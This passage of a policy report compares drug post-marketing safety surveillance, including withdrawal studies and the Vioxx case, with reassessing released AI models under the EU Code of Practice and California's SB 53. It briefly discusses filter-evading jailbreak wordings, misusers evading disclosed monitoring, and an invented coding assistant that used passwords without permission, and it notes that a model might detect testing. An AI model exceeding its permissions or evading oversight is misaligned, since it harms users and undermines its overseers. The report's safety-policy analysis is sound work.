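| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary warnings | 69% | First action after a median of 2.2 years |

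Each study used a broader definition than the one before, so these percentages don't show that drugs have become more dangerous. Of the 36 cancer drugs with a safety action, 33 had new ordinary warnings. Six got a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs, or 23%, had the kind of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

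Withdrawals are much rarer than warnings, accounting for only three of the 123 events in Downing's study. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, found that 22 of 528 drugs (4.2%) approved between 1990 and 2009 had left the market.

Lasser's figure of 10% understates a drug's lifetime risk, because the researchers could follow a drug approved in 1998 for only a couple of years. After adjusting for this with a standard statistical method, they estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

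Short follow-up also makes the delays look shorter, because a study that ends after ten years can't include a harm discovered in the fifteenth. In the first study by Lasser and several colleagues, half of the actions came within seven years. They later extended their work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. According to The Hospitalist, half of the boxed warnings in that study came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and one withdrawal came 30 years after approval. The median of 2.2 years for cancer drugs will probably rise as well, because the researchers had followed some of them for less than five years.

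In Downing's study, psychiatric drugs had almost four times the rate of safety events, and drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline also had about twice the rate, possibly because staff hurried or the applications were difficult. Quick reviews are not necessarily careless, since drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

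The later Lasser study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up approvals. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The researchers could not establish that the law caused the difference.

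### From the first report to withdrawal

A regulator can receive an early warning and still take years to act. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched medical journals and regulators' records worldwide for the first report of the adverse reaction that led to each drug's withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and three years for drugs launched after 1960.

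First reports of harm now arrive sooner after launch than they used to, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that this didn't lead to quicker decisions. A withdrawal in one country also didn't necessarily protect patients elsewhere. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

Withdrawal can be slow even after reports of deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), an earlier study by the same three researchers, examined 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 later. The delays had not become consistently shorter over 60 years. The researchers concluded that earlier action could have avoided some deaths.

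That is probably true, but these studies make the early warnings look clearer than they were, because they started with withdrawn drugs and worked backwards. A regulator reading the first report of a death doesn't know whether the drug will turn out to be dangerous. Many other drugs must have had a similar first report and no more after it, and these studies leave them out. To judge whether regulators were too slow, we would need to know how many harmless drugs they would have withdrawn by acting on every report of that quality.

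Regulators often acted on weak evidence even after the delay. For 71% of the 462 products, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports. That share has fallen over time, to 35% (nine of 26) for products launched between 2000 and 2008.

### Harms found late and harms never found

All these studies count harms that somebody eventually found, so the share that regulators miss altogether is unknown. Downing and colleagues reported a safety event for 71 of 222 drugs, or 32%. Suppose all 71 had a serious harm that nobody knew about at approval. Downing and colleagues would have reported the same 32% whether 90 or 180 of the 222 drugs had such a harm, but regulators would have missed it in 19 drugs in the first case and 109 in the second.

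Some of the 71 may have been false alarms. Varenicline, for example, fits the study's definition of a drug with a safety event, although the FDA later removed its boxed warning.

Some harms stay hidden for so long that whether they count as missed or found late depends on when the researcher stops looking. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* records that the first published report of an adverse reaction to norpseudoephedrine, an appetite suppressant, came 38 years after its launch. Anybody who had checked after 30 years would have found no such report. Other old drugs may also have harms that nobody has reported yet.

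A safety action can also be a sign of good surveillance. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that the FDA's safety communications showed it was following new drugs well. Two FDA officials, Robert Temple and Martin Himmel, had responded similarly to Lasser's first study, arguing that frequent label changes after approval are inevitable, as reported in *Safety of drugs not known for years study says*.

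The cancer-drug study gives this view some support. For 13 of the 52 drugs, the FDA had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The extra analyses may have uncovered harms that would otherwise have been missed. Or the FDA may have required them for drugs it already suspected, which would have had more safety actions anyway. If the first explanation is even partly right, some of the less closely examined drugs have undiscovered harms.

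### How much goes unreported?

The usual figure for under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, who compared the number of adverse reactions reported to regulators with the number found by closer monitoring. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the median under-reporting rate across 37 studies in 12 countries was 94%, so in a typical study regulators received reports of about six in every 100 reactions.

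More recent papers tend to repeat this figure or similar ones. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) puts under-reporting of serious reactions above 90%, but cites earlier work for that figure. Reporting rates vary widely between studies of particular reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, where the national reporting system received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, staff reported almost 72% of severe skin reactions.

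Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor would therefore be a mistake. Twenty reports would represent about 28 cases at the Australian rate and 500 at the Canadian one.

Even severe under-reporting doesn't always hide a new harm. If a drug causes 100 cases of a kind of liver failure that rarely occurs otherwise, and doctors report 6% of them, the regulator gets six reports. That may well be enough to start an investigation. The greater danger is a harm that doctors don't connect with the drug, because they will report almost none of the cases. Researchers can measure under-reporting only for reactions that somebody suspects, so their estimates leave these cases out.

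### Rofecoxib

The best-known example of such a harm comes from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. It was used mainly for arthritis and was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. More than 80 million people took it in the five years it was on sale.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the results of the VIGOR trial |
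| February 2001 | FDA staff prepare two reports on possible heart risks |
| April 2002 | The label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes |
| September 2004 | A second trial, APPROVe, confirms the risk, and Merck withdraws the drug |

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to test whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* says that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other. Those on rofecoxib had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, but 0.5% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. If the two groups were about the same size, that is around 20 patients compared with four.

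Patients in the trial had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, either because rofecoxib caused them or because naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right, but its published report favoured the second. Naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the observational studies of naproxen in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, which would have cut 20 heart attacks to about 17.

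The earlier trials had given little warning, partly because they excluded many people with heart disease. But *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8% of older people in Western Australia who took arthritis drugs in 2000 were also taking drugs for heart and circulatory disease.

Individual reports were even less informative. Almost a million Americans go to hospital with a heart attack every year, and many of them are old enough to have arthritis. A doctor treating a 72-year-old man after a heart attack would have thought of his age, smoking and blood pressure, and would have had no particular reason to suspect his painkiller.

 

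On the day Vioxx was withdrawn, Steven Galson, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that any reporting system has difficulty with very common events (Pink Sheet, *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx*, 2004). A model that made ordinary fraud somewhat more common would be just as hard to identify from incident reports.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database of reports would have shown. The association between rofecoxib and heart attacks crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was being withdrawn or was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of these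 heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and companies reported them afterwards, when publicity had given them a reason to.

The researchers searched for only a few specific diagnostic terms, so they may have missed earlier reports filed under other terms. By the end of 2001, reports in France already linked rofecoxib with serious clotting problems unusually often. An early signal may therefore have existed, though it was weak and scattered.

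### Would medical records have shown it sooner?

Medical records list a patient's prescriptions and heart attacks whether or not a doctor suspects a link. Patadia and colleagues searched European records covering 30 million people and found that a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable by the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and they acknowledge that getting access to the data might have delayed detection by six months or a year.

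Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied British records more carefully, using two methods. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and needed three years of data to find the effect. The second compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patient's use some months earlier, and needed two years. The second method cancels out fixed differences between people, such as sex or genes, but it can exaggerate a risk while a drug is becoming more popular, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in the later period.

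By May 2001, two years after the British launch, the FDA had already held the VIGOR results for almost a year, so the records wouldn't have been the first warning. They would have helped settle the argument about naproxen.

In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and found an unusual rise in January 2000, only eight months after rofecoxib's launch. Admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale than before and after. Rofecoxib can't plausibly account for most of an increase that large, so other causes probably contributed. American pharmacists dispensed about 25 million prescriptions for it in 2001. If each lasted a month, that was roughly two million patient-years of use. Even if the drug caused 16 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients every year, that would be about 34,000 heart attacks, less than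 4% of the national total.

### Could the FDA have acted earlier?

The APPROVe trial, which ended rofecoxib's sale, tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. It compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the extra risk of heart attacks and strokes, which became apparent after 18 months of treatment. The cardiologist Eric Topol put the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in *Failing the Public Health*, published soon after the withdrawal. He thought tens of thousands of people might have been harmed, and blamed both Merck's executives and the FDA's leaders.

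Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest a potential total of 1.3 million worldwide, which matches Topol's rate applied to all 80 million users. That total is almost certainly too high, because many people took rofecoxib for only a few weeks, far less time than the participants in APPROVe.

The strongest evidence that the FDA could have acted sooner comes from Jüni and colleagues, who pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 4.3. Another year of data hardly changed the estimate. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that the result depended on whether rofecoxib was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, and concluded that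 it should have come off the market several years earlier.

Fifty-two heart attacks is a small number, though, and nearly half of them probably came from VIGOR. With so few, a real difference between naproxen and the other comparisons could easily have gone undetected. In 2000, an official could reasonably have thought that naproxen explained part of the result.

But the FDA had choices besides withdrawing the drug or waiting. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged it to request another safety trial, but it settled for precautions on the label. The FDA had little legal power at the time to force a company to run such a trial, though it could have publicly pressed for one. If 0.5% of patients have a heart attack in a normal year and rofecoxib doubles that, a trial that followed about 9,300 patients for a year would have an 80%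 chance of detecting the difference. That is not much larger than VIGOR, which enrolled 8,076.

The FDA could also have issued a stronger warning, as it later did for rosiglitazone based on a much smaller estimated increase in heart attacks. Patients had other painkillers to choose from. The FDA would have struggled to defend a withdrawal in 2000 based on 52 heart attacks, but it could have defended a prominent warning and a placebo-controlled trial in 2001. It took 22 months after receiving VIGOR to add even an ordinary warning, and Merck had started the decisive trial for another purpose.

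## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

The FDA was slow to act on rofecoxib partly because the evidence was ambiguous, and AI developers face the same difficulty. But some differences between drugs and models make surveillance harder for AI, and a few make it much easier.

### A model's safety record can go out of date

A drug's effects depend largely on its molecule, whereas a model's abilities depend on the software around it as well as on its weights. For example, a new scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on one test. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that performance can change in a new setting, and that nobody can anticipate every result of two AI systems interacting. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about AI in hospitals: how well a drug's trial results hold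 up elsewhere depends mainly on the patients, while an AI system's results also depend on staff routines and the other software it works with.

A drug's record therefore becomes more reassuring with time, and regulators can concentrate on its early years. A model's record covers only the ways people have used it so far. Suppose a model has run for a million sessions without a certain kind of serious incident. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below three per million. Then somebody releases software that lets the model control a web browser, and the first 2,000 sessions with it also pass without an incident. The rate in browser sessions could still be as high as one in 670. The developer should start a new count for each major new tool and watch most closely in the months after it appears, however old the model is.

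*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American AI regulator modelled mainly on aircraft certification, accounts for this. The regulator and the developer would retest released models with the most advanced elicitation methods available at the time. Certificates would not need regular renewal.

### Misusers search for failures

A rare side effect usually stays rare because patients don't try to have it, but a rare failure of a model's safeguards may become common once people find it. Suppose a filter misses one harmful prompt in a million. Someone who finds a wording that gets through can use it repeatedly and post it online for others. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the risk from misuse, and developers need testers who search for failures as an attacker would.

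Publicity tends to increase reports about a drug, but it can reduce reports of AI misuse. If a developer announces exactly what its monitoring looks for, people misusing the model can evade detection, and reports may fall while misuse continues. Drug regulators can publish their statistical thresholds, but AI developers have good reason to keep some of their detection rules confidential.

Drug regulators do have some experience with people who adapt. Users of the opioid OxyContin crushed the tablets to get a slow-release dose all at once. In 2010 the manufacturer introduced a version that was harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin. Anyone who tracked only reports about OxyContin could have mistaken the new version for a complete success.

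However, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, explains that the FDA concentrates on product reliability and accidental misuse rather than on cases like this. AI companies therefore can't simply borrow its methods to address deliberate misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not themselves systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

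### The worst harms might happen only once

Suppose a drug kills 200 of the million patients who take it each year. If doctors report 6% of the deaths, the regulator gets about 12 reports in the first year. Now suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of helping somebody carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is also 200 a year, but there will probably be none in the first year.

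Even a long period without an attack is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the chance of an attack is 2% each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to carry this risk or none should still put the chance that it is dangerous at about 47% after those five years.

Drug regulators often wait for at least three reports before their software flags a problem. The same rule would flag a catastrophic AI risk only after three catastrophes. The evidence has to come earlier, from capability tests, failed attempts and near misses, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to report along with actual harm.

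Aviation is a better guide here. In early 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, the US aviation regulator grounded aircraft of that type for inspection, although nobody had died. *Certified Safe* cites the grounding as a model for AI. But the regulator knew which part had failed and what to inspect. A near miss with an AI model will often be harder to interpret.

Many AI harms resemble drug harms. Fraud, bad medical advice and chatbots that encourage self-harm affect people separately, so developers can detect a problem by counting cases. They also need an approach for catastrophic harms, because a system designed to count common harms could miss them.

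### One method can affect many short-lived models

The proportional reporting ratio compares one product with all the others, so it can't detect a problem that affects every product equally. Suppose 2% of the incident reports about each of ten models involve hacking. Somebody then publishes an attack method that works on all ten, and the share rises to 6% for each. Each model's ratio is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 before publication and 0.06 / 0.06 = 1 afterwards.

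Related drugs can share a side effect too, but they usually account for a small part of a database covering thousands of products. For AI, a regulator would have to compare reports from month to month as well as between models. It would also need reports from every developer in one place, since each one alone might see only two or three cases of a new method.

The first safety action on a drug often comes years after approval, and by that age an AI model would be several generations out of date. But Stein and Dunlop say that hundreds of millions of people use AI products in their daily lives, so a popular model can get far more use in a month than most drugs do in years. A common problem may therefore appear quickly if somebody is looking for it.

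Evidence about an old model can help people rate its successor, but relying on the similarity between them is risky. The FDA lets some medical devices onto the market because they are similar to devices it has already cleared. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how, over several generations, such devices have drifted away from the use that the agency first approved. Ratings could drift in the same way. If each of six new models scores 4 points higher on a hacking test than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the sixth model scores 24 points higher than the one that had the full assessment.

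### Open weights cannot be recalled

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find it. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors retrieved all 234 gallons that remained. Recalls are now routine, and Balendran and colleagues put the American average at more than 1,300 drugs a year.

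A closed model is even easier to withdraw than a drug, because it runs on computers that the developer controls or can cut off. For example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models under a US government order in June 2026 and restored them within weeks. Downloaded weights are harder to withdraw than a drug. Tablets get used up or expire, but a copy of a model works indefinitely, and its owner can make more copies for almost nothing.

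The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove models that prove harmful. Removal would deter casual users and slow a model's spread, but people who already had copies could still use them and share them elsewhere.

Reopening the rating of an open-weight model can still be worthwhile, because the response can target something other than the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives an example in its *Appendix*, a template for monitoring AI risks. If a model let someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions, the government could restrict access to either that class of model or the materials. For a model that finds software flaws, the equivalent would be to warn the software's makers so that they can fix the flaws before anyone exploits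 them.

Such measures are slower and less certain than switching off a server. Later surveillance can't undo a mistake, so developers need stronger evidence of safety before they release weights, and a larger safety buffer below the capability threshold.

### Where AI has the advantage

The developer of a closed model can log every session, including the prompts, the tools and the actions the model took, while drug regulators have no record as complete. Logs show how much people use the model, whereas adverse event reports don't show how much people use a drug. Logs also record failed attempts as well as successful ones. They are less informative about consequences. A log can show that a user obtained instructions for making a toxin, but usually not whether anybody made it.

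Developers can also repeat an incident. Doctors can sometimes do something similar by stopping and restarting a suspected drug, but they can hardly do so when the drug may have caused a heart attack. Balendran and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, in which investigators recreate the conditions of the error and then test each component's contribution separately.

In the invented example, a coding assistant used passwords without permission when a customer left it working overnight. Its developer could run the same task 200 times in a closed environment and might see the behaviour in 30 of those runs. It could then remove the instruction to finish the job whatever happened and run the task another 200 times. If only two of those runs went wrong, the instruction would be the most likely cause, and the developer would know this within a day or two without harming anyone. The result would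 be less reliable if the model detected that it was being tested, or if the original incident depended on a website that had since changed.

Safeguards are quick to change as well. A developer can tighten a filter on its own servers the same day, while a company that altered a drug's molecule would have a new drug to test. But frequent changes complicate surveillance, since evidence about March's filters may not apply to April's, and a fix can introduce a new fault. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers tell the regulator before fine-tuning a released model to correct a problem, and repeat a sample of the tests if the change is significant. The FDA already lets makers of medical software agree on some future changes with it in advance, so they don't need a new approval for each one.

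The logs contain private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, though some companies already scan chats to find accounts that state-backed hackers use. They mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect most people's privacy, but it would miss an individual planning an attack from a personal account.

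Removing names may not be enough, because what people write about their work or health can identify them. Balendran and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive records with synthetic data, or adding statistical noise to hide individuals. These techniques suit questions about how often something happens, but they are much less useful for investigating one strange incident, where the exact sequence of events matters. Letting a few authorised investigators see the original log is a better option in that case.

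### Who decides

The FDA can inspect a company's records, seize its products, impose fines and pursue criminal prosecution. Since 2007 it has also had the power to order new studies and label changes after approval, a power that would have helped with rofecoxib. The FDA had around 18,000 employees in 2022 and a budget of $8 billion in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

AI developers mostly rate their own models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) explains that outside evaluators in the United States test a model only if the company lets them, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A developer profits from leaving a rating alone, because raising it may mean paying for new safeguards and losing customers. Regulators' reluctance to remove old drug warnings suggests that they are biased toward caution, but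 they don't profit from leaving a rating alone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that assessments by companies themselves, or by auditors they hire, have consistently proved worse than assessments by governments or accredited outsiders. Much of the research it cites is about financial auditing, where standards are far more settled than in AI. That research supports the case for independence but can't show how much better independent AI ratings would be.

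### The case for and against an FDA for AI

Some proposals would forbid the release of a frontier model until a regulator had approved it. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they reason that a regulator would probably set a higher bar for release than the company would, so companies would test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely.

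The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours approval before release, because the company has to prove its case and the regulator learns from each application. The institute would start with light approval requirements and heavy disclosure requirements, then tighten the approval requirements as tests improved. It thinks a checkpoint works best when a risk can be identified but can't yet spread. That is a strong argument for checking open-weight models before release, since they spread irreversibly on the day they are released.

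Critics doubt that a regulator would know what to check. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's approved uses, and the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this limits the comparison.

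The number of models could also become a problem. *Certified Safe* would review models trained with computing power above a set threshold, assuming that few companies can afford the largest projects. But it cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as those at the threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have far too many models to examine if it kept the same threshold, and could miss dangerous ones if it raised it.

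*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises the constitutional objection that AI models produce speech, so compulsory approval could amount to prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before anyone has heard it. It recommends voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats instead. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) supports independent standards and audits but opposes a regulator under White House control.

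Regulators also find it difficult to stay independent of industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the agency on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help sell opioids.

The same problem arises with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026. He suggested that an industry-funded body, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, test models for up to 30 days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that a one-time certificate doesn't work for systems that keep changing. A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory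 body has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside the companies, as at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who stayed after a release could see new evidence as it arrived.

A regulator's powers after release matter more for reopening ratings than its power to approve. It could demand logs, order a retest and require stronger safeguards without having approved the model. *Certified Safe* contends that any regulator able to force a recall would effectively be an approval regulator. That seems too strong, because a regulator acting after release would have to justify its intervention, while a company seeking approval has to prove its product safe. The objections about delay and free speech are therefore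 weaker against these powers. The shortage of good tests and the risk of industry influence would remain, and the regulator would often act too late for open-weight models.

### Which drug-safety methods carry over

Balendran and colleagues recommend five practices from drug safety: regular evaluation after approval, incident reports that anyone can file, standard terms, investigation of causes, and clear information about known harms. They wrote mainly about AI in healthcare, where most harms are accidents, and they did not test whether the practices work for AI.

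Some drug-safety practices would need changes for general-purpose models. European drug labels, for example, sort side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least one patient in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). A developer could use the same bands for how often an agent exceeds its permissions in a particular kind of task, but they would be misleading for jailbreaks, because a method that almost nobody knows today may be in wide use next week.

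| | Practice in drug safety | How it applies to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfers** | Standard report forms and terms | Reports also need the model version, tools and safeguards |
| | Stopping and restarting the suspected cause | Safer and faster than with patients |
| | Power to order studies after release | Retests can take weeks instead of years |
| **Needs changing** | Comparing each product's reports with the rest | Compare with earlier periods too |
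| | Closest monitoring in the early years | Start again when a major tool or method appears |
| | Frequency of each harm on the label | Use for accidents, not deliberate misuse |
| **Does not transfer** | Waiting for several cases | Fails if the first case could be a catastrophe |
| | Recall | Impossible once people have downloaded the weights |

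## What do current laws and company policies treat as grounds for reassessment?

Current laws and company policies use three kinds of trigger for reassessing a released model. The first is a set date, such as every six months, whatever has happened in between. The second is a particular event, such as a break-in or the publication of a new scaffold. The third is a condition declared in advance. The developer writes down at release what would make the rating wrong, and reassesses if that comes true.

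Suppose the developer of the invented coding assistant had written in January that its rating assumed no public scaffold could raise the assistant's score on its cyber tests above 30%. When the new scaffold appeared in March, the developer could have settled whether it mattered by running the tests.

### Who the European Code covers

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act binds developers of the most advanced general-purpose models whether or not they sign the Code. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

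OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

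Enforcement also depends on staff, because a regulator can't enforce an event trigger if it doesn't know that the event has happened. Developers send their reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. In July 2025 the drafters recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

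### What makes a European justification out of date

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The justification must include the safety margin left for later gains in capability, for tests that didn't reveal everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around. The signatory must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold.

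The list is more useful when its conditions are specific. Anyone could check a condition about a public scaffold and a score of 30%, but "if misuse becomes much easier" commits a developer to very little. Measure 7.2 doesn't require numbers, and a developer with vague conditions will have fewer reassessments to pay for. The AI Office sees the full list, but an outside researcher who finds that a condition has been met may not know it was on the list.

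Measure 7.6 contains all three kinds of trigger. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds, and each could apply to a case like those in the right-hand column.

| Ground for an update | A case that might qualify |
|---|---|
| A condition listed under Measure 7.2 has come true | Token prices fall to the level that the developer named as its limit |
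| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and access let it do) change materially, for example through more training, new tools or more inference compute | New software lets a chatbot control a web browser |
| The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially | Companies start leaving a coding assistant to work unattended overnight |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model "or a similar model" | Spies break into companies with a competitor's coding agent |
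| Evaluation methods improve materially, or other evidence suggests the assessment was materially inaccurate | AISI finds that larger token budgets let models manage much longer cyber tasks |

The grounds about similar models and better evaluation methods are the broadest, because they can apply even when nothing has happened to the developer's own model. The standard of evidence is also fairly low, since it requires reasonable grounds rather than proof. But the measure sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change. A developer could decide that an incident with a competitor's model did not undermine its own justification, and the AI Office could dispute that only if it knew about the incident.

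Updating a Model Report amounts to reopening the rating, because Measure 1.2 requires the developer to repeat the full assessment, although it can keep any parts of the old one that still apply. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. Measure 4.2 also provides for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary.

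The Code's timing rules are much stricter for changes the developer makes itself. A developer that gives a model a new tool must finish the assessment before customers get the tool. If an outsider builds the tool, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update. The AI Office could hear about a serious break-in within days, under the separate rules on incident reports, and then wait months for the new assessment. Once the developer confirms an update, it normally has five business days to share it. The FDA, by comparison, sets itself deadlines for evaluating a signal.

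### The six-month update and its exceptions

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's criteria.

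The exception for unchanged models could defeat much of the purpose of reassessment if developers assume that a model is unchanged whenever they have left its weights alone. That assumption would be hard to reconcile with Measure 7.6's list of grounds, which includes new tools and extra inference compute as possible changes to a model. But developers often have to test a model to find out whether its capabilities have changed, so those who use the exception honestly will still do much of the work of a reassessment.

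The six-month rule also stops applying as models age. If a company releases a better model every four months, each model may drop out of the company's most capable group before its first update is due, even if millions of people still use it. After that, only events and declared conditions can prompt a new assessment.

### Monitoring between updates

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess a model throughout its life, partly by running quick tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point can be a date, a rise in inference compute, or wider user access. If the quick tests or other evidence look worrying, the developer examines the model more closely or begins a full assessment.

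Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Its suggestions include rewards for people who report faults, anonymous reporting channels, public leaderboards, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. It also suggests searching code repositories and forums for new patterns of use, which might reveal a dangerous scaffold before anyone causes harm with it.

Independent evaluators don't share the developer's interest in leaving a risk rating unchanged. Signatories must also give them free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and except in unusual cases they can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

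Measure 1.3 applies to the company's Framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk across all its models. Signatories must assess their Framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. A near miss with a similar model can be enough to require an early assessment. If the assessment finds a fault in the testing procedure, the developer has reason to doubt every rating based on that procedure.

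### California's narrower duties

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 7.6. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

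These duties concern the framework, new releases, and use inside the company. If outsiders find a dangerous new use for a model the developer hasn't changed, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reassess the model unless the developer's own framework does.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company broke a promise to retest every model twice a year than a promise to retest "as needed". The law may therefore discourage companies from setting the specific triggers that would make frameworks most useful.

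### How Anthropic replaced its retesting rule

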